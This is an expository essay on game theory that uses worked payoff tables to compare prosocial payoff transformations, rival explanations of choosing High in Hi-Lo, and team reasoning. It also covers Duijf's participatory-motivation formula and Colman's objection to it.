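Prosocial payoffs can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game like Hi-Lo, for example when a lone cooperator does very badly. Hi-Lo therefore matters even though few real situations give people identical payoffs in every outcome.

| Second dilemma, given payoffs | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
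|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −2, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, −2 | 2, 2 |

In the first dilemma, cooperating always lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 2. Here both amounts depend on what the partner does. If the partner cooperates, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 5. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 4 and raises the partner's by only 2.

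Suppose player 1 puts a weight of *w* on player 2's payoff. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* and defecting is worth 4 − 2*w*, so cooperating is better when *w* is greater than 1/5. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −2 + 4*w* and defecting is worth 2 + 2*w*, so cooperating is better only when *w* is greater than 2. Between these values, a player wants to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector. When both players have a weight of 1, they value each outcome at the sum of the two payoffs:

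| Second dilemma, effective payoffs at *w* = 1 | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |

Subtracting 2 from every payoff and halving the results gives the Hi-Lo matrix, with cooperation as High and defection as Low. The players no longer have conflicting interests, but each still has to predict what the other will do.

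Concern for the other player makes cooperation easier to reach. For weights *w* between 1/5 and 2, cooperating is the better choice if the probability that the partner cooperates exceeds (4 − 2*w*)/(3 + 3*w*). With a weight of 1/2, a player must be more than 67 per cent confident that her partner will cooperate. With a weight of 1, she must be more than 33 per cent confident, and with a weight of 1.5, about 13 per cent is enough. Cooperating is better whatever her partner does only when the weight exceeds 2, meaning that she values her partner's payoff more than twice as highly as her own.

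Gold and Sugden give another example, with payoffs of 10 for exploiting a cooperator, 8 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 0 for the exploited player. If both players maximise the average payoff, mutual cooperation is worth 8, mutual defection 6, and either mixed outcome 5. In both examples, two defectors get a higher total than a defector and a cooperator. A player who switches to cooperating alone therefore lowers the total, even if she wants to raise it. In the first dilemma, a lone cooperator raised the total from 2 to 3, so a weight of 1 was enough to make cooperation dominant.

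Inequity aversion leaves a similar problem. In the second dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator is 6 ahead, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once *β* exceeds 1/6, but mutual defection remains one too, as it did in the first dilemma. Gold observes that payoff transformations tend to make the outcomes in which only one player cooperates less attractive, without making it any worse to defect against a defector. She counts Cristina Bicchieri's theory of social norms among these transformations. In that theory, people prefer to follow a norm if they believe that enough others will follow it and expect them to do the same, so they too need to form a belief about others before they know what to do.

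According to Gold and Colman, altering the payoffs of the Stag Hunt can at best turn it into a Hi-Lo game. Extreme altruism would solve Aumann's version, however. If the partner hunts hare, a player who gives the partner's payoff a weight of *w* relative to their own gets 8*w* from hunting stag and 7 + 7*w* from hunting hare. Stag therefore becomes dominant when the weight exceeds 7. With any smaller weight, hunting hare together remains an equilibrium.

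### Rival explanations of choosing High

People do choose High, so several theorists have tried to explain the choice without team reasoning. The table lists the choices that follow from five of these explanations in Hi-Lo, Aumann's Stag Hunt and the second dilemma, using the given payoffs.

| Explanation | Hi-Lo | Stag Hunt | Second dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff-dominance principle | High | Stag | Defect |
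| Equal probabilities | High | Hare | Defect |
| Cognitive hierarchy | High | Hare | Defect |
| Strong Stackelberg reasoning | High | Stag | Defect |
| Berge equilibrium | High or Low | Stag | Cooperate |

Pulford and colleagues object that Harsanyi and Selten's payoff-dominance principle describes the choice of High without explaining why or how players make it. The principle also fits poorly with individual rationality, because no individual chooses an equilibrium. Harsanyi and Selten themselves wrote that payoff dominance rested on collective rationality and risk dominance on individual rationality. Martin Hollis and Robert Sugden argued in 1993 that only players who think of themselves as a team have a reason to follow such a principle. If they are right, the principle depends on team reasoning, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

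A second explanation assumes that the other player is equally likely to choose High or Low, because there is no evidence favouring either. High then has an average payoff of 1 and Low an average payoff of 1/2. Colman replies that the other player can follow this reasoning, so she will foresee the choice of High and be certain to choose High herself, which contradicts the assumption that her two choices were equally likely. High is still the better choice, since the corrected belief favours it even more strongly, but players who know how each other reason cannot hold the belief on which the argument depends. The method also selects hare in the Stag Hunt, so it cannot explain why people would choose the better equilibrium when doing so is risky.

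People sometimes defend High without probabilities, on the grounds that its best result is better than Low's and its worst is no worse. Colman refutes this argument with a small change to the game. Adapted to the payoffs here, the change gives player 2 a payoff of 3 instead of 0 when she chooses Low and player 1 chooses High. Low is now dominant for player 2, so player 1 should expect Low and choose it too. But the argument still implies that he should choose High, because his own payoffs have not changed.

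Cognitive hierarchy theory drops the assumption that all players are equally rational. Level-0 players choose at random, level-1 players choose the best reply to level-0 players, level-2 players choose the best reply to a mixture of the two lower levels, and so on. In Hi-Lo, level-1 players choose High because it does better against random choices, and players at every higher level choose High because they expect it from most of those below them. The reasoning is no longer circular because it starts from level 0. Pulford and colleagues find it implausible that everyone above level 0 believes that others reason less deeply than they do. They consider the Stag Hunt a more serious problem. There, level-1 players hunt hare because it does better against a random partner, and players at higher levels do the same.

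Strong Stackelberg reasoning, which Colman developed with Bacharach and others, assumes instead that each player chooses as if the other could foresee her choice and would make the best reply to it. In Hi-Lo, she imagines that the other would answer High with High, giving her 2, and Low with Low, giving her 1, so she chooses High. In the Stag Hunt, she compares 9 with 7 in the same way and chooses stag. Colman and Bacharach proved in 1997 that this method works in every two-player game in which one outcome is better for both players than any other. Players follow the method only when the resulting choices form an equilibrium, so the theory makes no prediction in other games.

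Stackelberg reasoning is hard to justify here because the players choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's choice. Colman acknowledges that it implies a form of evidential decision theory, in which a person judges an action by what she would expect to happen if she learned that she had chosen it. Choosing High may be evidence that a similar person will also choose High, but it does not cause her to, so many decision theorists reject this way of choosing. Pulford and colleagues respond that players need not believe that anyone can foresee their choices, and may run through the imagined sequence as a mental shortcut. This is a plausible account of how some people think, but a player who knows that the sequence is imaginary still lacks a reason to expect High from the other player.

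Berge equilibrium replaces self-interest with mutual support. In a two-player Berge equilibrium, neither player can raise the other's payoff by changing only her own action. The Berge equilibria of a game are the Nash equilibria of the matrix formed by swapping the two players' payoffs in every cell. In the second dilemma, cooperating gives the partner 3 instead of −2 if the partner cooperates, and 4 instead of 2 if the partner defects, so mutual cooperation is the only Berge equilibrium. In Hi-Lo, the two payoffs in each cell are equal, so swapping them changes nothing. If both players choose Low, neither can help the other by switching, so both choosing Low remains an equilibrium alongside both choosing High.

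Some of these rules work better when combined with prosocial payoffs. A level-1 player in the cognitive hierarchy hunts stag if her weight on the other player's payoff exceeds 0.6, and she cooperates in the second dilemma if it exceeds 5/7. Two Stackelberg reasoners with a weight of 1/2 also cooperate in the second dilemma, because each compares 4.5 for mutual cooperation with 3 for mutual defection. These players still choose as individuals, but they rely on both their concern for others and an assumption about how others reason.

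## How agency transformation works: team reasoning step by step

A team reasoner can choose High in Hi-Lo without first predicting what the other player will do.

### The procedure

Team reasoning has four steps. The player identifies the team, ranks the combinations of actions its members could take, finds the best combination, and does her own part in it. Suppose both players reason this way, this is common knowledge, and the team ranks combinations by the players' average payoff. The table gives the averages for Hi-Lo and the two dilemmas. When only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0 in the first dilemma, while in the second the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2.

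| Average payoff | Hi-Lo | First dilemma | Second dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose High / both cooperate** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Only player 1 does** | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Only player 2 does** | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Both choose Low / both defect** | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose High, so each chooses High. In both dilemmas, the best combination is for both to cooperate, so each cooperates. Neither player looks for a best reply to the other's choice. In the second dilemma, a team reasoner compares the 2 from mutual defection with the 3 that the pair would get if both switched to cooperating.

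The steps need not be conscious. In *Team Reasoning*, Gold treats them as a description of the goal and logic behind a person's behaviour, and leaves open what happens in her mind. Bacharach did not expect people to be able to identify the principles behind their conclusions, even when those principles were sound.

### Schemas of practical reasoning

Gold and Sugden write team reasoning as a schema, a list of premises followed by a conclusion about what to do. In their schema for an individual, I must choose left or right, each choice leads to a certain outcome, and I prefer the outcome of left, so I should choose left. The collective version replaces "I" with "we" and single actions with combinations of actions. They argue that the two schemas are so alike that if one is valid, the other must be too.

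Yet the schemas can seem to contradict each other. In the first dilemma, a player can conclude both "I should defect" and "we should not both defect". Gold and Sugden reply that she cannot consistently accept both sets of premises. One set assumes that she is an agent pursuing her own objectives, and the other assumes that the pair is a single agent pursuing its objectives. They therefore add premises about agency. From the viewpoint of one member, the premises are:

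1. I am a member of the group *S*.
2. It is common knowledge in *S* that each member identifies with *S*, which means thinking of it as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge in *S* that each member wants the team payoff *U* to be as high as possible.
4. It is common knowledge in *S* that the combination *A* gives a higher *U* than any other combination.

The conclusion is that I should choose my part of *A*. In Hi-Lo, *S* is the two players, *U* is the payoff they share, and *A* is both of them choosing High.

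These premises concern the group that the members identify with, what they want, and which combination is best. None of them is a prediction of what the other player will choose. Under best-reply reasoning, a player should choose High only if she expects the other to choose High, but the conclusion of the team schema is not conditional on that expectation.

When *S* contains only one person, the schema becomes ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden can therefore treat the individual in standard game theory as a one-member team.

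### Teams and their payoffs

A model of team reasoning adds to a standard game the group that each player identifies with and a payoff function for each group. A player's own payoffs are the payoff function of the group that contains only her. A player may then choose differently in the same game depending on which group she identifies with.

Suppose three neighbours share an overgrown path, and each can clear part of it. Clearing a part takes 5 from the payoff of the person who does it and adds 2 to the payoff of each of the three. If Ana reasons as an individual, clearing her part changes her payoff by 2 − 5 = −3, so she leaves it. If she identifies with a team of herself and Ben, clearing it changes their total payoff by 4 − 5 = −1, so she still leaves it. If she identifies with all three neighbours, clearing it changes their total payoff by 6 − 5 = 1, so she clears it. Gold notes that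 there is little or no research on which team people identify with when they belong to several.

Only some members of a group may identify with it, and theorists disagree about what those members should do.

### Team benefactors and team reasoners

A team benefactor and a team reasoner can have the same goal. Petersson (2016), in *Team Reasoning and Collective Intentionality*, compares them in two versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that differ in the same way as the first and second dilemmas. Benefactors always cooperate in one version but may both defect in the other. In the second dilemma, a benefactor who expects her partner to defect will also defect, because defecting gives an average of 2 and cooperating gives an average of 1. A team reasoner compares all four combinations of choices and cooperates.

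The benefactor asks "What should I do for us?" and the team reasoner asks "What should we do?" Petersson argues that they decide from different perspectives. He compares this with a person who has just phoned home and remarks that it is raining. She means that it is raining at home, although her words mention no place. Similarly, a person can intend something from her group's perspective even if the group is not part of what she intends.

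If Petersson is right, people can have intentions about their group without being team reasoners. The philosopher Michael Bratman analyses shared activity in terms of individuals who each intend that "we" do something through plans that fit together. Petersson points out that two such people could still both choose Low, because each could want the best for the pair but expect the other to choose Low. He does not count this against Bratman, who never claimed that shared intentions would solve Hi-Lo.

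Petersson also agrees with Binmore that rational players defect in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. A single agent that chooses among all four combinations of moves is not in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so he sees team reasoning as changing the game rather than solving it.

### What the team wants

Team reasoning usually changes the payoffs as well as the agent. In the first dilemma, an individual prefers exploiting her partner, which gives her 3, to mutual cooperation, which gives her 2. A team that ranks combinations by their average payoff prefers mutual cooperation, which averages 2, to exploitation, which averages 1.5. In Hi-Lo, the average equals each player's own payoff in every cell, so only the agent changes, which makes Hi-Lo the clearest test of what the change of agency adds.

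Several theorists, including Bacharach in his 1999 article, have used the average of the players' payoffs as the team payoff. One difficulty is that averaging requires comparing utilities between people. A person's utilities represent only her own preferences, and multiplying them all by 10 does not change what she prefers. If we multiply player 1's utilities by 10 in the first dilemma, the average becomes (20 + 2)/2 = 11 for mutual cooperation and (30 + 0)/2 = 15 when player 1 exploits player 2. Exploitation is now the team's best combination, even though neither player's preferences have changed. The average is meaningful only if the players' payoffs can be measured on a common scale.

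Bacharach later proposed a weaker condition, which Gold describes as the one criterion that advocates of team reasoning seem to share. The team's ranking should be Paretian, meaning that the team should prefer one outcome to another if it is at least as good for every member and better for at least one. This is enough to select High in Hi-Lo without comparing one member's payoff with another's. In the first dilemma, it places mutual cooperation above mutual defection, but it does not rank mutual cooperation against exploitation, because the exploiter prefers exploitation. Bacharach suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that teams settle such conflicts using principles of fairness like those in John Nash's theory of bargaining.

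A team that maximises the average may also sacrifice one of its members. In *Team Reasoning and a Rank-Based Function of Team's Interests*, Karpus and Radzvilas (2014) change one number in the first dilemma, so that player 1 gets 5 instead of 3 for exploiting player 2. Exploitation now averages 2.5 and mutual cooperation still averages 2, so the team's best plan is for player 1 to defect while player 2 cooperates and gets nothing. Another of their examples compares an outcome that gives the players 10 and 1 with one that gives them 4 each. The unequal outcome again has the higher average, 5.5 compared with 4.

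Karpus and Radzvilas think nobody would willingly join a team on these terms, and that real teams would choose mutual cooperation in the altered dilemma and the outcome that gives each player 4 in the other game. They accept that people make sacrifices for those they love, but argue that the individual payoffs should already reflect this. Bacharach allowed for sacrifice for the team, and thought identifying with a group could explain why members of nationalist movements are willing to die for their cause.

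Sugden's theory avoids sacrifice by requiring mutual advantage. In *Team reasoning and intentional cooperation for mutual benefit* (2014), he holds that team members pursue their common interests and do not maximise a common utility function. He counts a combination as mutually beneficial if it needs every player's participation and gives each player more than the most she could guarantee herself whatever the others did. In the altered dilemma, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation passes the test because it gives each of them 2, while exploitation fails because it leaves player 2 with 0.

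However, mutual benefit alone does not solve Hi-Lo. Neither action guarantees a player more than 0, so both choosing Low passes the test as well as both choosing High. Karpus and Radzvilas therefore add an efficiency condition, which gives the players a reason to prefer the combination that is better for everyone.

### Own or group payoffs, individual or group reasoning

A theory of cooperation can use individual or group payoffs, and its players can reason as individuals or as a group. The table classifies the main theories on both points and shows what their players choose, on the assumption that groups prefer any combination of choices that is better for every member.

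| Payoffs | Reasoning | Theories | Hi-Lo | First dilemma | Second dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Own** | Individual | Standard game theory | High or Low | Defect | Defect |
| **Group** | Individual | Team benefactors, act utilitarianism | High or Low | Cooperate | Cooperate or defect |
| **Own** | Group | Sugden's mutual benefit, Gauthier's theory, virtual bargaining | High | Cooperate | Cooperate |
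| **Group** | Group | Bacharach's team reasoning, Regan's cooperative utilitarianism | High | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Inequity-averse players and players with a small concern for others reason as individuals, but they do not fit neatly into the table because their effective payoffs are neither purely their own nor the group's.

Players who reason as a group but keep their individual payoffs need a standard that they could all accept. If each player looked for the combination that was best for herself, each would want to exploit the other in the dilemmas, and both would defect. The philosopher David Gauthier proposes that rational players follow a single set of directives that is efficient and divides the gains from cooperation fairly. In virtual bargaining, a theory developed by Jennifer Misyak, Nick Chater and others, people ask what they would agree to if they could bargain. If the answer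 is obvious, they act on it without actually bargaining. Gold observes that such theories put individuals before the team because they define acceptable outcomes by what each member would accept.

### When two combinations tie

The fourth premise of the schema requires one combination to be better than all the others. If two tie for best, as the two ways of matching do in Schelling's game of heads or tails, the schema gives no conclusion. Gold and Sugden leave open what a team reasoner should do in that case.

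Ties can also occur in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If a lone defector in the first dilemma gets 5 instead of 3, the average payoff is 2.5 when exactly one player cooperates and 2 when both do. The team now wants one player to cooperate and the other to defect, but the procedure does not settle which player should do which. If both defect, each expecting the other to cooperate, both get 1. Many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma exclude such payoffs by requiring that mutual cooperation be better for each player than an equal chance of being the lone defector or the lone cooperator.

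One solution is for the team to compare rules instead of combinations. Karpus and Radzvilas report that some economists understand team reasoning as a search for a rule that would solve the coordination problem to everyone's benefit. The rule "say the word that comes to mind first" would lead most pairs to say "heads". In Sugden's account, team reasoners can also coordinate by following existing practices.

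A team that reasons about rules may pass over the options with the highest payoff. Suppose two options give each player 5 if the players match, but the players can't tell the options apart. If they pick between them at random, they match only half the time, for an average of 2.5 each. If a third option gives each player 4 and both can recognise it, choosing it is the better rule.

### How people come to think as a team

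Bacharach believed that people do not choose to identify with a group. He called the concepts a person uses to think about a situation her frame, and he compared the frames "I" and "we" to the two ways of seeing a drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. He expected Hi-Lo to bring "we" to mind in most cases, but the Prisoner's Dilemma to do so less reliably, because a player may notice that her partner could double-cross her. Sugden leaves more to choice. Gold explains that Sugden's players must decide whether to endorse team reasoning even after they see the problem as one for the group, and that they act on it only if they are assured that the others will too. Susan Hurley went further and argued that a person should choose whichever unit of agency best achieves her goals. But Bacharach and Sugden both hold that every goal belongs to some agent, which leaves no neutral standpoint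 from which to choose between "I" and "we". Petersson cites a related argument by Elisabeth Pacherie about the Prisoner's Dilemma. If thinking as "we" leads to cooperation and thinking as "I" leads to defection, the choice between them has the same payoffs as the original game, so a self-interested player would choose to think as "I".

### Beliefs about what others will do

Two people can have intentions that fit together without acting together. In Gold and Sugden's example, two people want the same resource, and both expect one of them to demand all of it and the other to back down. Each intends to make the best reply to the other, but they are not cooperating. Gold and Sugden propose that an intention is collective when it results from team reasoning. Roth (2014), in *Team Reasoning and Shared Intention*, calls the intention a person has when acting with others a participatory intention,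 and doubts that team reasoning can produce it without a belief about what the others will do.

Roth's argument starts from the idea that a person can intend only what she can settle by intending it. Suppose the best plan for Ana and Ben is to lift a sofa together, and neither can move it alone. Ana can judge this plan best, but she cannot rationally intend to lift her end unless she has reason to think Ben will lift his. Bacharach had argued that doing one's part follows logically from the team's conclusion. On his view, a walker who believes that she and an oncoming walker should both keep left has to accept that she should keep left herself. Roth replies that rationality requires people to intend the means to the ends they intend, but not the means to every outcome they rank highest.

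Gold answers a similar doubt about doing one's part by comparing a team with a single person over time. Someone who plans on Monday to study on Friday relies on her later self to do it, although by then she may have reasons to do something else. The comparison suggests that theories of individual planning have a similar difficulty, but it does not explain why Ana may count on Ben.

Another problem is that evidence about the other player can make team reasoning unnecessary. If a player in Hi-Lo has evidence that her partner will choose High, her best reply is High. Roth argues that evidence that her partner is a team reasoner has the same effect, because it is evidence that the partner will choose High. Intending to choose High if her partner does would not solve this problem, since she could equally intend to choose Low if her partner does.

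Roth concludes that defenders of team reasoning need to justify, without appeal to evidence, a player's belief that her partner uses it too. If team reasoning is clearly the rational way to think about Hi-Lo, a player may presume that her partner thinks that way, unless she has evidence to the contrary. This keeps team reasoning distinct from best-reply reasoning, but Roth acknowledges that it will not persuade people who see no need to go beyond standard game theory.

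Browne (2018), in *Why Should We Team Reason?*, objects more broadly that the conditions needed to make team reasoning rational for a team member also make joining a team unnecessary. She argues against Hurley that people can get the benefits of coordination and cooperation without joining a team, and that they will often do better by reasoning as individuals.

The objection is strongest in Hi-Lo, where a player who knows that her partner is a team reasoner can choose High as an individual. But she can predict her partner's choice only because her partner reached High by team reasoning. If both are individual reasoners and each knows this about the other, neither has a basis for the prediction, and each player's choice again depends on what she expects the other to choose. The objection therefore explains how one player can do without team reasoning when her partner uses it, but not how both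 could do without it.

In the first dilemma, team reasoning is still needed even when the player knows that her partner will cooperate. An individual who cares only about her own payoff would defect and get 3 instead of 2, whereas a team reasoner would cooperate. Browne's other point applies here, since the player would do better for herself by staying out of the team. A person who identifies with a group can use team reasoning to work out what to do, but it does not give her a self-interested reason to identify with the group. According to Gold, neither Bacharach nor Sugden thought it could.

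## Whether team reasoning can be rewritten as a payoff transformation

In Hi-Lo, both players choosing Low remains an equilibrium when payoffs are transformed to reflect concern for others, inequity aversion or kindness, but team reasoning excludes it. Many theorists have concluded that no believable change of payoffs could achieve what team reasoning does. Gold and Sugden, for example, found it hard to see how any such change could make High the only solution. Duijf (2021), in *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning*, calls this the incompatibility claim and rejects it. His first three theorems confirm that the familiar transformations fail, but he then constructs a new one that leads individual reasoners to the same choices as team reasoners.

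### Participatory motivations

Duijf assumes that people care about the group actions they take part in. He took the idea from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who argued that people who act together each intend to contribute to a collective outcome. Duijf's formula is:

effective payoff = *γ* × own given payoff + *δ* × best team payoff still possible given one's own action

Both weights are at least 0. To find the second term, a player holds her own action fixed, considers everything the others might do, and takes the highest team payoff that could result. In Hi-Lo, the team payoff can simply be the amount that each player gets. A player who chooses High could be part of a combination worth 2, while a player who chooses Low could be part of one worth at most 1. These values stay the same whatever her partner actually does. Player 1's effective payoffs are therefore:

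| Hi-Lo, player 1's effective payoffs | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses High** | 2*γ* + 2*δ* | 2*δ* |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | *δ* | *γ* + *δ* |

If player 2 chooses Low, player 1 gets 2*δ* from High and *γ* + *δ* from Low, so she prefers High exactly when *δ* exceeds *γ*. If player 2 chooses High, she prefers High as long as either weight is positive. So when *δ* exceeds *γ*, High is her dominant strategy, and both players choosing Low is no longer an equilibrium. Only one player needs such weights for both to choose High, because her partner's best reply to High is High.

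With *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 2, for example, High is worth 6 to her if her partner chooses High and 4 if her partner chooses Low, while Low is worth 2 and 3 respectively. With *γ* = 1 and *δ* = 1/2, the values are 3 and 1 for High and 1/2 and 3/2 for Low, so both equilibria remain. The second term still makes High more attractive, because High is now the better choice if the probability that her partner chooses High exceeds one sixth, compared with one third in the original game.

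The formula can give different values to outcomes with the same payoffs. If *γ* = 0 and *δ* = 1, a player values a mismatch at 2 if she chose High and at 1 if she chose Low, although both players get nothing either way. In Duijf's interpretation, the player who chose High believes she did her part towards both choosing High, even though her partner did not. He calls such motives process-oriented because they concern how an outcome came about. He points out that Rabin's model of kindness also depends on what the players could have done instead.

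In Hi-Lo, if *γ* and *δ* add up to 1, this formula gives the same effective payoffs as the form of morality in which a player gives some weight to what she would get if her partner made the same choice. Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, discusses the extreme case, a Kantian player who judges an action only by what would happen if everyone chose it.

The two ideas give different results when people need to do different things. Suppose two travellers get 3 each if player 1 drives and player 2 reads the map, 2 each if they swap roles, and nothing if both do the same job. A Kantian player gets 0 whether everyone drives or everyone reads the map, so she has no reason to prefer either. Under Duijf's formula with *γ* = 0 and *δ* = 1, driving is worth 3 to player 1 and reading the map is worth 2. These values are reversed for player 2, so player 1 drives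 and player 2 reads the map, and they get 3 each.

### The general result and its limits

Duijf's fourth theorem states that in Hi-Lo, some payoff transformation makes both players choosing High the only equilibrium. His fifth theorem extends this result to other games when all the players belong to a single team, one combination of actions gives a higher team payoff than any other, and the players have a *γ* of 0 and a positive *δ*. That combination is then the only equilibrium.

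A player who does her part in the best combination keeps that combination possible, so her effective payoff is *δ* times the highest team payoff in the game. Any other action rules that combination out, and no other combination is as good, so her effective payoff is lower. Doing her part is therefore strictly better than any other action, whatever the other players choose.

The theorem does not apply when two combinations tie for best. In Schelling's game of heads or tails, saying "heads" and saying "tails" both leave a team payoff of 5 possible. A player with a *γ* of 0 is indifferent between them, so every combination is an equilibrium, including the mismatches. With any positive *γ*, the mismatches are no longer equilibria, but *γ* does not determine which word the players should say. Team reasoning does not select between tied combinations either.

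The condition that everyone belongs to the team is also necessary. Suppose Ana and Ben form a team, and Carl is an outsider who prefers not to help them. If Ana and Ben both go left, they get 10 each with Carl's help and nothing without it. If they both go right, they get 5 each whatever Carl does, and if they split up they get nothing. The best team payoff still possible is 10 for going left and 5 for going right, because the formula includes the outcome in which Carl helps. Ana and Ben would therefore go left and get nothing, whereas a team that predicted Carl's refusal would go right and get 5 each.

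Some theories of team reasoning lack the team payoff that the formula requires. Sugden's theory of mutual benefit, for example, has no common utility function. One could assign a team payoff of 1 to every mutually beneficial combination and 0 to the rest, but the team would then get 1 whether both players chose High or both chose Low, and the formula would favour neither action. Duijf sets this theory aside because it allows both players to choose Low, and he keeps the original aim of explaining why High is the only rational choice.

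### Colman's mimicry theorem

Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, accepts Duijf's theorems but not his interpretation of them. He argues that a payoff transformation can mimic any theory that predicts a particular combination of actions. The modeller gives every player 1 if that combination occurs and 0 otherwise. In Hi-Lo, the result is:

| Hi-Lo, Colman's effective payoffs | Player 2 chooses High | Player 2 chooses Low |
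|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses High** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 chooses Low** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Colman suggests a natural psychological reading, in which the players want the best outcome so much that they regard all the others as equally bad. He finds this more plausible than Duijf's player, who, when she chooses Low and her partner chooses High, thinks of herself as having taken part in both choosing Low. But the same method would also work for a theory that predicted Low, or any other combination of choices, so reproducing a theory's predictions this way does not show that the theory is a payoff transformation. Colman adds that team reasoning theorists had the standard transformations in mind and never meant to deny that some conceivable transformation could select High.

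He mistakenly states in his proof that the transformed game's only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose High. Both choosing Low is also an equilibrium, because each player then gets 0 and would still get 0 after switching alone.

The problem grows with the number of players. If two or more players depart from the predicted combination, no single player can restore it, so everyone gets 0 whatever any one of them does, and the result is an equilibrium. A combination is not an equilibrium only when exactly one player departs, since that player would gain by switching back. If each player has two actions, five of the eight combinations are equilibria with three players, and 1,014 of the 1,024 are with ten.

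Either of two repairs would save the argument. One is to assume that players avoid weakly dominated actions, meaning actions that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. Low is weakly dominated in Colman's game because it always yields 0, while High yields 1 if the partner also chooses High. This assumption goes beyond best-reply reasoning, under which a player has a reason to avoid Low only if she sees some chance, however small, that her partner will choose High.

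The other repair makes each player's payoff depend only on whether she does her own part in the predicted combination. In Hi-Lo, she gets 1 for choosing High and 0 for choosing Low, whatever her partner does. High is then strictly better for each player, so both choosing High is the only equilibrium. This works for any predicted combination in any game, so Colman's general point holds. It also brings his transformation closer to Duijf's. When *γ* is 0, Duijf's player gets 2*δ* for High and *δ* for Low whatever her partner does, which is the same preference on a different scale.

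Colman's method requires the modeller to know what a theory predicts before assigning the payoffs, whereas Duijf's formula requires only a team payoff for each combination, from which the prediction follows. A modeller could make either Duijf's formula or team reasoning trivial by choosing the team payoffs to fit the desired answer. If the team payoff is 1 for any one combination and 0 for the rest, team reasoners will choose that combination. Istrate notes that a team perspective might even justify one prisoner sacrificing himself so that the other goes free. Duijf's formula and team reasoning therefore both need some independent restriction on team payoffs, such as Bacharach's condition that the team prefer whatever is at least as good for every member and better for at least one.

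### Transformations that depend only on outcomes

Many payoff transformations, including social value orientation and inequity aversion, make the value of an outcome depend only on the given payoffs each player receives. One can derive the exact condition under which such a transformation rules out both players choosing Low.

Hi-Lo has three distinct payoff outcomes: 2 each, 1 each and nothing each. The two mismatches count as one outcome because both give each player nothing. As in Duijf's first three theorems, both players choosing Low stops being an equilibrium only if at least one player prefers nothing each to 1 each. Both choosing High remains an equilibrium only if each player also values 2 each at least as highly as nothing each. At least one player must therefore rank 2 each at or above nothing each, and nothing each above 1 each.

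Suppose a player values both choosing High at 2, choosing differently at 1, and both choosing Low at 0. High is now dominant, because it is worth 1 more to her than Low whatever her partner chooses. But she has an odd preference: she would rather they each get nothing than 1 each. In Colman's transformation, by contrast, those two outcomes have the same value, so a player has no reason to leave the Low equilibrium.

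The preference looks even stranger outside Hi-Lo. If she could choose between giving both players 1 and giving both players nothing, she would give them nothing. She might reply that she minds getting 1 only when 2 was available, but then her effective payoff depends on the alternatives as well as the outcome.

A second game shows that no fixed preference of this kind can work in general. Suppose matching on High pays 3 each, matching on Low pays 2 each, and a mismatch still pays nothing. To rule out Low, at least one player must prefer both getting nothing to both getting 2. But in the original game, both players had to value both getting 2 at least as highly as both getting nothing, so no pair of players can meet both requirements. A transformation that selects High in both games must therefore depend on something besides the payoffs people receive, such as who chose which action or what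 else the players could have achieved.

### Payoffs that are already utilities

Colman's other main objection is that the utilities in a matrix already include any wish to take part in a good group action, so there is nothing left to transform. Changing them would produce a different game, and solving that game would not solve Hi-Lo.

Duijf's account can still explain experiments despite this objection, because he begins with material payoffs. People who play Hi-Lo for money may care about the group actions they take part in. If they care enough, their game is not Hi-Lo in utilities, and they can choose High by ordinary individual reasoning. However, the theoretical puzzle is about players whose game is Hi-Lo in utilities, and Duijf's transformation does not give them a reason to choose High.

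One could make a similar complaint about team reasoning, which Petersson regards as changing the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than solving it. In Hi-Lo, a single agent who chooses among the four combinations has no partner to coordinate with. Petersson nevertheless distinguishes a change of perspective from changes such as promises backed by sanctions. Sanctions alter what each individual prefers, whereas a player can take the team's perspective without changing any individual's payoffs. Unlike a payoff transformation, team reasoning can therefore start from a matrix of utilities.

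### Where the search for the best combination takes place

When *γ* is 0, a participatory player and a team reasoner make nearly the same calculation. In Hi-Lo, the team reasoner compares all four combinations of choices, finds that both choosing High is best, and does her part. The participatory player searches the same four combinations in two stages. She first finds the best combination that includes her choosing High, worth 2, and the best that includes her choosing Low, worth 1. She then chooses the action with the higher value. Colman calls the formula a roundabout way of reverse-engineering the team's solution, since team reasoners already maximise the team payoff.

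Duijf leaves open whether participatory motivations exclude every form of collective reasoning. If people can work out the team payoff only by reasoning as a team, his formula presupposes the reasoning it was meant to replace. This is not a serious problem in Hi-Lo, where each player can use her own payoff as the team payoff. But she still has to consider her partner's actions as parts of combinations she might join. An altruist predicts her partner's action and then chooses a best reply. A participatory player with a *γ* of 0 does not use such predictions, so in this respect she is closer to a team reasoner than to an altruist.

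Colman considers the remaining difference decisive because Duijf's player is an individual who maximises an individual payoff, whereas team reasoning requires a change of agent. Duijf anticipated this argument and doubted that anyone could assess it without a clearer account of what it means to reduce one kind of reasoning to another. Testing it on people would also require a reliable way to find out how they reason. He concluded that defenders of the incompatibility claim would have to look beyond choices to things like beliefs, expectations and feelings.

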